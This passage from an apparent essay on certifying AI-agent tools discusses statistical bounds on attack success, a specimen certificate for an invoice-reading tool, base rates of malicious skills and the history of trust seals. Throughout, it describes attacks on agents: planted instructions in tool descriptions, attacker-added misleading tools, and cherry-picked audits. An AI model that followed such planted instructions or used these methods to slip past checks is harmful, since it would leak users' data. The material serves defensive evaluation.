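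The results for the full product, which adds a program that monitors the agent's behaviour, raise a further doubt. It blocked 80.2 per cent of the harmful payloads, about 190 more than the open-source version, and 0.6 per cent of the legitimate ones. If those 190 were real attacks, the open-source version missed them, so its recall on real attacks was below 100 per cent. Otherwise, the monitor blocked harmless messages and its higher recall is no improvement. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the software, which is one more reason to have someone else decide before the test which payloads are real attacks. A report should at least give both figures and the number of cases behind each exclusion.

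Sambrook and Sovio also left out some results, but for a better reason. They ran their attacks on a fourth model, Minimax-M27, which followed the hidden instructions in only 1 of 48 unprotected runs. Since the model refused almost every attack without protections, blocked attacks would have been no evidence that the protections worked. Leaving it out makes the threat look larger, because it raises the success rate of unprotected attacks from 14.1 to 18.1 per cent. It also makes the guarantee look weaker, since another 48 runs without a successful attack would have lowered the upper bound from 2.1 to 1.5 per cent while adding almost no evidence. The paper reports the excluded results, so readers can calculate these figures themselves.

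The paper also reports that one model's failure rate without protection was 14.6 per cent in the main test and 21.7 per cent in an earlier test through a different hosting service. A model's name is evidently not enough to reproduce a result, so an issuer should also record who hosted the model.

### An attacker who refines over several rounds

When an attacker learns from each attempt, the attempts can't be independent. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, solve this problem by treating the whole series of attempts as one trial. Their method measures how often an agent picks a suitable tool after an attacker has added misleading ones to the collection. They first called it ToolCert, and a later version of the paper, *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, renames it CATS, for Certification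 of Agentic Tool Selection. Each trial works as follows:

1. The tester draws a user's request at random. A search program picks the ten most relevant of about 300 tools, and the agent chooses one of the ten from their descriptions.
2. The attacker, another language model, adds a few tools of its own. It can't alter the existing tools or the agent, but it can copy a real tool's parameters or add words such as "v2" or "official".
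3. If the agent chooses wrongly, the trial ends and counts as a failure. If it chooses correctly, the attacker learns which tool it chose and rewrites the misleading ones.
4. The agent passes the trial only if it chooses correctly in every round, up to a maximum of ten.

After n trials with k passes, CATS calculates a lower bound on the agent's accuracy by the Clopper–Pearson method. The bound is the accuracy p_L at which k or more passes would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent:

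Pr[at least k passes in n trials, if the accuracy is p_L] = 0.025.

For example, an agent that passed 80 of 100 trials would have a lower bound of about 71 per cent.

The agents did far worse than that. After one round of refinement, the bound fell below 20 per cent for attacks on the search program and on the agent's choice. After ten rounds, it fell close to zero for the strongest attacks. In a separate experiment, the agent's accuracy was 91 per cent without an attack and 28 per cent with one. When the testers guaranteed that the right tool was among the ten, accuracy under attack rose only to 44 per cent, so a better search program would solve only part of the problem.

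These results are for four small models, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Phi-4, which are old by now, so we can infer little about current agents from the percentages. Yeon and colleagues describe the bound as a guarantee of "worst-case performance", which is too strong. The bound applies to average accuracy over random requests against one particular attacker, and a more skilful attacker could push that accuracy lower. This matters much less here than it would for a reassuring result, because the accuracy is already poor and a stronger attacker would only make it worse.

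An issuer can count its own trials in the same way. The invoice reader's threat model allows an author three submissions a year, so one trial is a test attacker who uses all three and learns from each verdict. If 30 such attackers all fail to get a certificate, n is 30 and the upper bound is 9.5 per cent. Counting the 90 submissions separately would give 3.3 per cent, which is not a useful bound for an author who is allowed three attempts.

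### Claims that need different evidence

Some claims don't need a failure rate at all. Sambrook and Sovio divide theirs into three classes according to the evidence that can support them:

- A deterministic claim follows from a fixed rule. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the user registers the hash of the document to be signed, and the system then refuses to sign a document with any other hash. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the code and testing it.
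- A probabilistic claim concerns something that sometimes fails, such as the filter. It needs trials, preferably with attacks that somebody else wrote.
- An architectural claim concerns what an attacker could reach in the first place. An agent can't read the private key from a file if no such file exists, and a reviewer can confirm that by looking.

The combined result of 0 in 144 mixes two of these classes. In 36 of the runs, the attacker tried to steal a key file that wasn't there. In the other 108, the hash comparison would have stopped any attempt to sign a different document. A confidence bound describes neither class well, because these attacks never work if the code is correct, while an attacker who finds a bug may succeed every time. The runs are best treated as a test of the code, much like the perfect scores in the robot marketplace.

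Sorting claims this way also shows which part of a system produced a result. In another test, the user hadn't registered a document, and again no attack succeeded. A rule that sends every signature request to a person stopped the attacks, while the filter approved all 264 requests. But no person took part. In the attack runs, the requests timed out and the system refused them, while in the harmless runs the test program approved them automatically. The perfect scores therefore hold only if the user rejects every attack and accepts every legitimate request.

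A certificate for the invoice reader would contain claims of all three classes. The deterministic claim would be that the host rejects a package with the wrong hash. The probabilistic claim would be that the examination would catch a hidden counter. The architectural claim would be that the server can't misuse the department's mail password, because it doesn't have the password.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) makes a related distinction between the verdicts of proof checkers and those of fuzzing. A proof checker can establish a theorem under a stated specification and assumptions. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, can show only that no failure occurred during that campaign.

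### What a pass tells the user

The accounts department wants to know how likely it is that a tool which passed is malicious. Recall and the false positive rate aren't enough to answer that, because the answer also depends on the base rate, the share of tools that were malicious before anyone examined them. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

Pr[malicious, given a pass] = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

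*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) collected 98,380 skills from public registries, picked out 4,287 suspicious ones, and confirmed 157 as malicious by checking their behaviour. This gives a base rate of 0.16 per cent of all the skills collected.

Suppose a scanner with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate examined the whole collection. It would catch about 141 of the malicious skills and miss 16. It would also flag 4,911 of the 98,223 harmless skills and pass the other 93,312. The chance that a skill which passed is malicious is 16 in about 93,300, or 0.017 per cent, roughly a tenth of what it was before the scan.

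With a recall of only 10 per cent, the scanner would miss 141 malicious skills, and a pass would lower the chance that a skill is malicious only from 0.16 to 0.15 per cent. Its seller could still truthfully advertise that 99.85 per cent of the skills it passes are harmless, even though 99.84 per cent of the skills were harmless before the scan.

Only 2.8 per cent of the roughly 5,050 skills flagged by the better scanner would be malicious, so its flags are less informative than its recall suggests. The results are similar for skill-vetter, which had the highest F1 in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where it missed 7.0 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of harmless ones. On this collection, a pass from skill-vetter would lower the chance that a skill is malicious to 0.012 per cent, and 2.3 per cent of its flags would be correct.

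The base rate is uncertain. Yang and colleagues confirmed only 95 of the 157 skills as malicious under their stricter definition, but the original researchers checked only skills that had already looked suspicious, so they may have missed others. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills in a collection of about 150,000, also counting only skills that its own scanner had flagged. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a far higher figure from Cisco, which said in March that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20 per cent of that marketplace. The table applies the same 5 per cent false positive rate to each base rate.

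| Malicious before the scan | After a pass, recall 90% | After a pass, recall 10% | Share of flags that are correct, recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (95 of 98,380) | 0.010% | 0.09% | 1.7% |
| 0.16% (157 of 98,380) | 0.017% | 0.15% | 2.8% |
| 0.27% (400 of about 150,000) | 0.028% | 0.25% | 4.6% |
| 20% (ClawHub during the campaign) | 2.6% | 19% | 82% |

A tool that passes the same scanner has a one in 10,000 chance of being unsafe in one marketplace and a one in 40 chance in another, because the base rates differ. An issuer therefore shouldn't print a single probability that a certified tool is safe. It can publish its recall and false positive rate, along with the sample used to measure them, and let users apply the base rate of the marketplace where they found the tool. That rate may still not fit certified tools, since the authors who apply for certificates may be more or less honest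 than average.

The calculation also assumes that malicious tools resemble those used to measure recall. If the malicious tools came from adaptive authors, whose tools always pass, a pass would slightly raise the chance that a tool is malicious, from 0.160 to 0.168 per cent, because the scanner would remove only harmless tools.

### Results that the author doesn't show

The base-rate calculation also assumes that the user would have heard about a fail. Imamura's system shows why that assumption may not hold. Like the sealed server of Chaki and colleagues, it lets a company prove that its secret source code passed an audit. Protected hardware runs the audit and signs the verdict together with a hash of the code and the audit's settings. Remote attestation then lets a customer check that a server is running a program built from that code. In the prototype, the hardware runs Bandit, a security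 scanner for Python programs.

A dishonest developer who can't forge a verdict can still run many audits and show customers only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore reads a verdict as showing only that one audit produced these results with these settings. Other audits may have failed.

Choosing among results in this way can remove most of the value of a pass. Suppose ten issuers each have a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and their errors are independent. A malicious author who applies to all ten has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, chance of getting at least one certificate. If all authors apply to all ten and show one pass, the chance that a tool with a pass is malicious is about 0.10 per cent, compared with 0.017 per cent for a single issuer. This happens even if every issuer reports its own examination truthfully. If a scanner's verdicts vary from run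 to run, an author may be able to get a pass by applying repeatedly to the same issuer.

Imamura recommends that customers specify the audit settings they require rather than accept any verdict a developer presents. A customer could insist on a certificate from one named issuer, using one named version of its audit. The developer could then no longer choose between issuers or settings, but could still repeat the same audit until the tool passed. To prevent that, the issuer would have to record each submission in a public log before the audit starts, and add the verdict afterwards whether or not the tool passed. A user could then see that version 1.4.0 passed on the third attempt, and ask what had changed since the first two.

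## A complete certificate, written out

The example below is a complete certificate for version 1.4.0 of the invoice reader. The tool, issuer, tests and results are fictional.

| Field | Specimen entry (fictional) |
|---|---|
| Release | Invoice reader 1.4.0. Package with all its libraries and manifest: SHA-256 9f2c…e41b. Definition (name, description, input schema): SHA-256 03d7…a86c. |
| Covered property | The release sends the content of invoices only to the text-recognition service named in its manifest. "Sends" includes anything an agent sends because the tool's description told it to. |
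| Threat model | An author who controls the whole package, knows the method and the detection rules but not the sample invoices, can use any AI system on general sale on 1 September 2026, works for up to ten days, and may submit three times a year. Also a distributor who can alter any copy of the package or certificate. |
| Forgery claim | A host that meets the conditions below rejects any package, definition or certificate that the issuer did not sign. This assumes that nobody can break Ed25519 or SHA-256 and that only the issuer has its private key. |
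| Evasion claim: method | Two reviewers read the description and traced every line of code that can open a connection. An agent using model M, version 3, then processed 200 new invoices in a sandbox that recorded every connection and message. |
| Evasion claim: result | No violation found. This was the second submission; the issuer rejected the first on 3 August 2026. Both are in its public log. |
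| Evasion claim: test record | From April to June 2026, 60 hired attackers with the budget above tried to get a harmful tool past this method. Of 30 who hid the harm in code, 1 succeeded (95% upper bound 14.9%). Of 30 who hid it in the description, none did (9.5%). |
| Host conditions | The host runs the server locally, compares both hashes before loading and the definition's hash before every call, and checks the expiry date and the list of withdrawn certificates daily. It got the issuer's public key through a channel that neither the author nor the agent can write to. |
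| Exclusions | False results, including false bank details; instructions that a supplier plants in an invoice; unnecessary invoices sent to the declared service, and what that service does with any of them; leaks through timing; authors who work longer than ten days; all other releases. |
| Dates | Examined 14–25 September 2026. Issued 1 October 2026. Expires 31 March 2027. |
| Counterexamples | If invoice content reaches any other destination on a host that meets the conditions, send the issuer the package hash, the input and a record of the connection. The issuer answers within two working days, tries to reproduce the case within ten, publishes the outcome, and withdraws the certificate if the case is real. |

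### Why each field is there

The release entry has two hashes because the description can change while the package stays the same. A change to either cancels the certificate. In Metere's similar rule for skills, a test result applies only to the exact manifest the examiner tested, and any edit to the skill cancels the result.

The covered property specifies the data, the action and the permitted destination, so two people who watch the same run should be able to agree on whether the tool violated it.

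The threat model is weaker than the one drafted earlier, which allowed the author six months of a skilled programmer's time. Sixty test attackers working six months each would need thirty years of labour, and this issuer could pay for only ten days each. It lowered the budget to the ten days it had tested and listed authors with more time than that under the exclusions. The certificate looks less impressive, but the issuer has evidence for what remains.

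The forgery claim includes its assumptions because a reader who sees only the claim can't tell that it fails if someone steals the key.

The evasion claim has three fields. The method and result describe this release, and the test record describes the examination in general. A clean result means little if most harmful tools also get one. The issuer reports the two kinds of attack separately because an attacker will choose whichever works better.

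The department can check its own software against the host conditions, and if the software doesn't meet one of them, the department can't rely on the certificate. The exclusions should list anything a customer might otherwise assume, such as that the bank details are correct.

The certificate lists the examination date separately from the issue date so that the issuer can't make old evidence look new by signing it again. The last field defines a counterexample and commits the issuer to publishing what it finds, so outsiders can see how it handles complaints.

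### Adding up the risks

The earlier bound on the risk of loading a harmful tool covered only forgery and evasion. A host can also accept a tool that violates the covered property because the tool changed after the issuer signed, or because an assumption was false. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

Pr[host accepts a violating tool] ≤ Pr[forgery] + Pr[evasion] + Pr[change after issue] + Pr[failed assumption].

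The events don't have to be independent. The sum describes an attacker who is trying to succeed, so it isn't the share of certified tools that are harmful.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, prove a bound of the same form for agents that act on screenshots and documents. In their system, a gate lets the agent click or send something only if separate checking programs have confirmed every fact that makes the action safe, such as that the user trusts the recipient. The chance that a false claim by the model turns a refusal into permission is at most

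δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p.

Here δ_schema is the chance that the list of required facts is incomplete, δ_impl is the chance that something bypasses the gate, and ε_p is the chance that a checking program confirms the false fact p. After Zhang and colleagues strengthened the checking programs, none of 1,700 attacks of 17 kinds got through, compared with about 15 per cent before. But for 12 tool interfaces, the lists of required facts were at first only 46 per cent complete, which measuring the checking programs alone would not have revealed. The lists became complete after repairs that ended with an expert's approval.

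Issuers may be tempted to multiply error rates instead of adding them. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of hidden connections would together miss 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but 10 per cent if they always overlook the same ones. Zhang and colleagues use such a product for checkers that confirm the same fact, and warn that it is too optimistic when the attacker controls what several of them look at. (They assume only that each pair of checkers is independent, which isn't enough to justify the product for three or more.)

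The next table uses invented numbers for the invoice reader. The evasion term in the table is the upper bound, 14.9 per cent, because the attacker can choose to hide the harm in code.

| Term | As certified | With a longer key | With a better examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Evasion | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.030 |
| Change after issue | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Failed assumption | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
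| Sum of the known terms | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.040 |

The longer key makes forgery 10¹⁶ times less likely but leaves the sum unchanged to more than twenty decimal places. The better examination, which none of 99 new test attackers got past, cuts the sum by three quarters. An issuer with money for only one improvement should spend it on the examination.

The last term has no number because nobody knows how likely it is that someone will steal this issuer's key or that the host's checking code has a serious flaw. Leaving the term out amounts to entering zero. A guess of 0.001 would be hardly better, since readers would take it for a measurement. The issuer should write "unknown" and state the total conditionally, as "at most 15.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the listed assumptions hold".

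### Phrases and their replacements

An issuer who writes a careful certificate can still misrepresent it with one word in a press release. The replacements below use the specimen's invented results.

| Weak phrase | What is wrong with it | Accurate replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Secure" | It names no harm and no attacker | "We found no undeclared destination for invoices in release 1.4.0" |
| "Verified" | It could mean anything from a signature check to a full review | "Two reviewers traced every line of code that can open a connection" |
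| "Tamper-proof" | Anyone can alter a copy | "A host that compares the hashes refuses an altered copy" |
| "Stops 100% of attacks" | It omits how many attacks there were, and of what kind | "None of 30 test attackers got a harmful description past us; the true rate could be as high as 9.5%" |
| "No known vulnerabilities" | It omits who looked, where and when | "On 25 September 2026 we searched these two public databases for the package and its libraries and found no entries" |
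| "Safe for payments" | Nobody examined this | "We did not check the bank details that the tool returns" |
| "Continuously certified" | It could mean that the issuer only renews its signature | "Last examined on 25 September 2026; expires on 31 March 2027" |

Each replacement is longer because it includes a claim that a critic could disprove. Even "tamper-evident", the usual correction for "tamper-proof", is too strong if the host never compares the hashes. Zhang and colleagues are careful to describe their gate's perfect score as "a design property conditional on verifier correctness".

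### What people read into a simple mark

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to their visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million popular websites. He judged the sites by ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose programs entered a fresh e-mail address in each site's forms, counted the messages that followed, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware. By this measure, 50 of the 924 certified sites (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the uncertified sites.

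A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found the seal on 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites and 0.17 per cent of trustworthy ones. He attributes this to adverse selection, in which a seal from an issuer that checks little attracts sites that need to look better than they are. The pattern over time fits this explanation. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006, although he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

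TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also said that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of distrust, and that one of the four bad examples Edelman had named was on TRUSTe's customer list only by mistake. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

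TRUSTe was right that the two measured different things. One certified site shared its users' addresses so widely that a single sign-up brought 485 e-mails a week, but its privacy policy allowed this. The seal could be accurate about the policy and still mislead a visitor who took it as a sign of a decent business. But a harsh standard can't easily explain the gap, because Edelman applied the same standard to uncertified sites. The gap also remained when he compared only sites that offered downloads or e-mail forms, which have more ways to fail. We can't infer much about recall from a 12 per cent rejection rate unless we know how many applicants should have failed.

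Later evidence against TRUSTe is independent of SiteAdvisor. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, approved a final order against the company after alleging that between 2006 and 2013 it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual re-examinations it had promised. The agency called seals and certifications "persuasive to consumers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). A customer could have noticed a missed re-examination if each seal had shown the date of the last completed one.

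Edelman found better results for BBBOnline, a rival with stricter checks. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites, or 1.0 per cent, were untrustworthy. But the difference from uncertified sites wasn't statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate was that certified sites were less trustworthy, though that wasn't significant either. Strict checking may avoid adverse selection, but these figures don't establish that the seal helped anyone choose a trustworthy site.

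The browser padlock raises a different problem, because the check behind it works but many users misunderstand what it covers. The padlock shows that nobody on the network can read or alter what passes between the browser and the website. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, all at Google, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users about what the icon means. Only 11 per cent expected a secure connection alone. Another 59 per cent expected a secure connection and other protection, and 30 per cent expected only other things, such as protection from fraudulent sites.

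Google cited this research when it retired the padlock icon. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that 11 per cent "correctly understood the precise meaning". That is fair, but it leaves out that 70 per cent knew the padlock had to do with the connection. Most of them also read too much else into it, which was dangerous because nearly all fraudulent sites had the padlock too. Chrome replaced it with a neutral settings icon and kept its "not secure" warning for unencrypted sites.

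The same survey contains the best argument for keeping a mark. When participants looked at an unfamiliar but legitimate online shop, 74 per cent said they would probably go on with their order if they saw the padlock, compared with 53 per cent for the neutral icon and 50 per cent for no icon. Removing a familiar mark can therefore drive customers away from honest sellers. The participants were imagining a purchase, and the survey had just asked them to think about security, so the real effect is probably smaller. Chrome also ran a field experiment, which Panditrao, O'Brien and Stark had announced in 2021. According to Chromium Blog, users opened the site's settings more often and didn't express confusion, but the blog gives no figures and doesn't report on purchases.

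One of Google's reasons doesn't apply to agent tools yet. By 2023, over 95 per cent of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows used a secure connection, so the padlock no longer distinguished between sites. Few tools have a certificate, so a mark would still distinguish those that do. A warning on every uncertified tool would appear so often that users would soon ignore it.

### Are such certificates worth issuing?

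Most people won't read eleven fields, and marketplaces will want a badge. A short verdict can still state its scope, as in "Sends invoices only to its declared service. Bank details not checked. Valid to 31 March 2027." It can link to the full certificate, and the host's software can compare the fields with the department's policy without a badge.

The padlock survey only partly supports this reply. Among participants who had noticed that the padlock was missing, willingness to buy rose from about 20 to 78 per cent once they saw a panel with details. But the panel's security details were about the connection, which is a poor reason to trust a shop. The details reassured people, but there is no sign that they understood them. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues didn't test a verdict with its limits written into it, so an issuer should try its wording on users and ask them what they think it covers.

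Publishing the exclusions could also help attackers. A malicious author can learn from the specimen that nobody checked the bank details, which saves some time. But the author could learn the same thing by reading the published method or submitting test versions, while the department has no comparable way to find out. Metere publishes a list of failures that his comparison of log and changes can't detect. One occurs when another program alters a file between the first snapshot and the agent's first action. An operator who knows this can lock the files during a run. An unrepaired flaw in a particular release is different, and the issuer should withhold the certificate until the author has fixed it.

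Cost is a more serious problem. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnline up to $7,000, which a volunteer who maintains a free tool won't pay. Strict checking was also slow. BBBOnline had a backlog, issued only 631 privacy seals, and later closed the programme to new applicants. The 60 test attackers in the specimen measure the method, so an issuer can spread their cost over every tool it examines. Automatic tests are cheap, but each release needs two reviewers to trace the code by hand, which is expensive.

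Marketplaces or large customers could pay instead of authors, which would also reduce a conflict of interest. As Edelman points out, an issuer that earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a refusal loses money by being strict. Charging the same fee for either verdict fixes that, but an issuer that depends on authors for repeat business still has a reason to please them. Edelman suggests making issuers liable for negligent certificates or having regulators publish complaints. Neither makes a careful review cheaper, so many small tools will probably remain uncertified.

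Some engineers would rather spend the money on controls that work while the tool runs. In VentureBeat, Nik Kale proposes placing a program between the agent and the tool to make three checks on every call. It confirms that the tool is the one the agent accepted, stops the tool if it contacts an undeclared address, and compares the answer with the declared format. Kale estimates that a simple version adds less than 10 milliseconds per call. The program would stop the invoice reader with the hidden counter when it first contacted its second server, even if an examiner had missed the counter. Kale warns that relying on signatures alone would repeat the early mistake with website certificates, which established who ran a site but not whether to trust it.

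Kale nevertheless wants both layers, because a run-time check needs something to compare the tool with, such as a list of permitted addresses that someone other than the author has reviewed. In his table, he also rates run-time checks as little help against malicious descriptions, such as the one with instructions for the agent to e-mail invoices to an "archive".

Certificates can also help decide which actions a person has to approve. Metere argues that if the host asks about every irreversible action, busy operators will approve everything without looking, so it should ask only about what nobody has verified. He gives no measurements, but the argument is plausible, except for messages the model composes. As the two mail skills showed, evidence about code alone can't justify leaving those messages unchecked.

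The department can use the specimen's exclusions to decide where to keep those approvals. If a user asked about a scan, the agent could send it to the declared service without approval. It would need approval to send other invoices, because the issuer excluded unnecessary data, and to pay into a new bank account, because nobody checked that the tool returns the right account.
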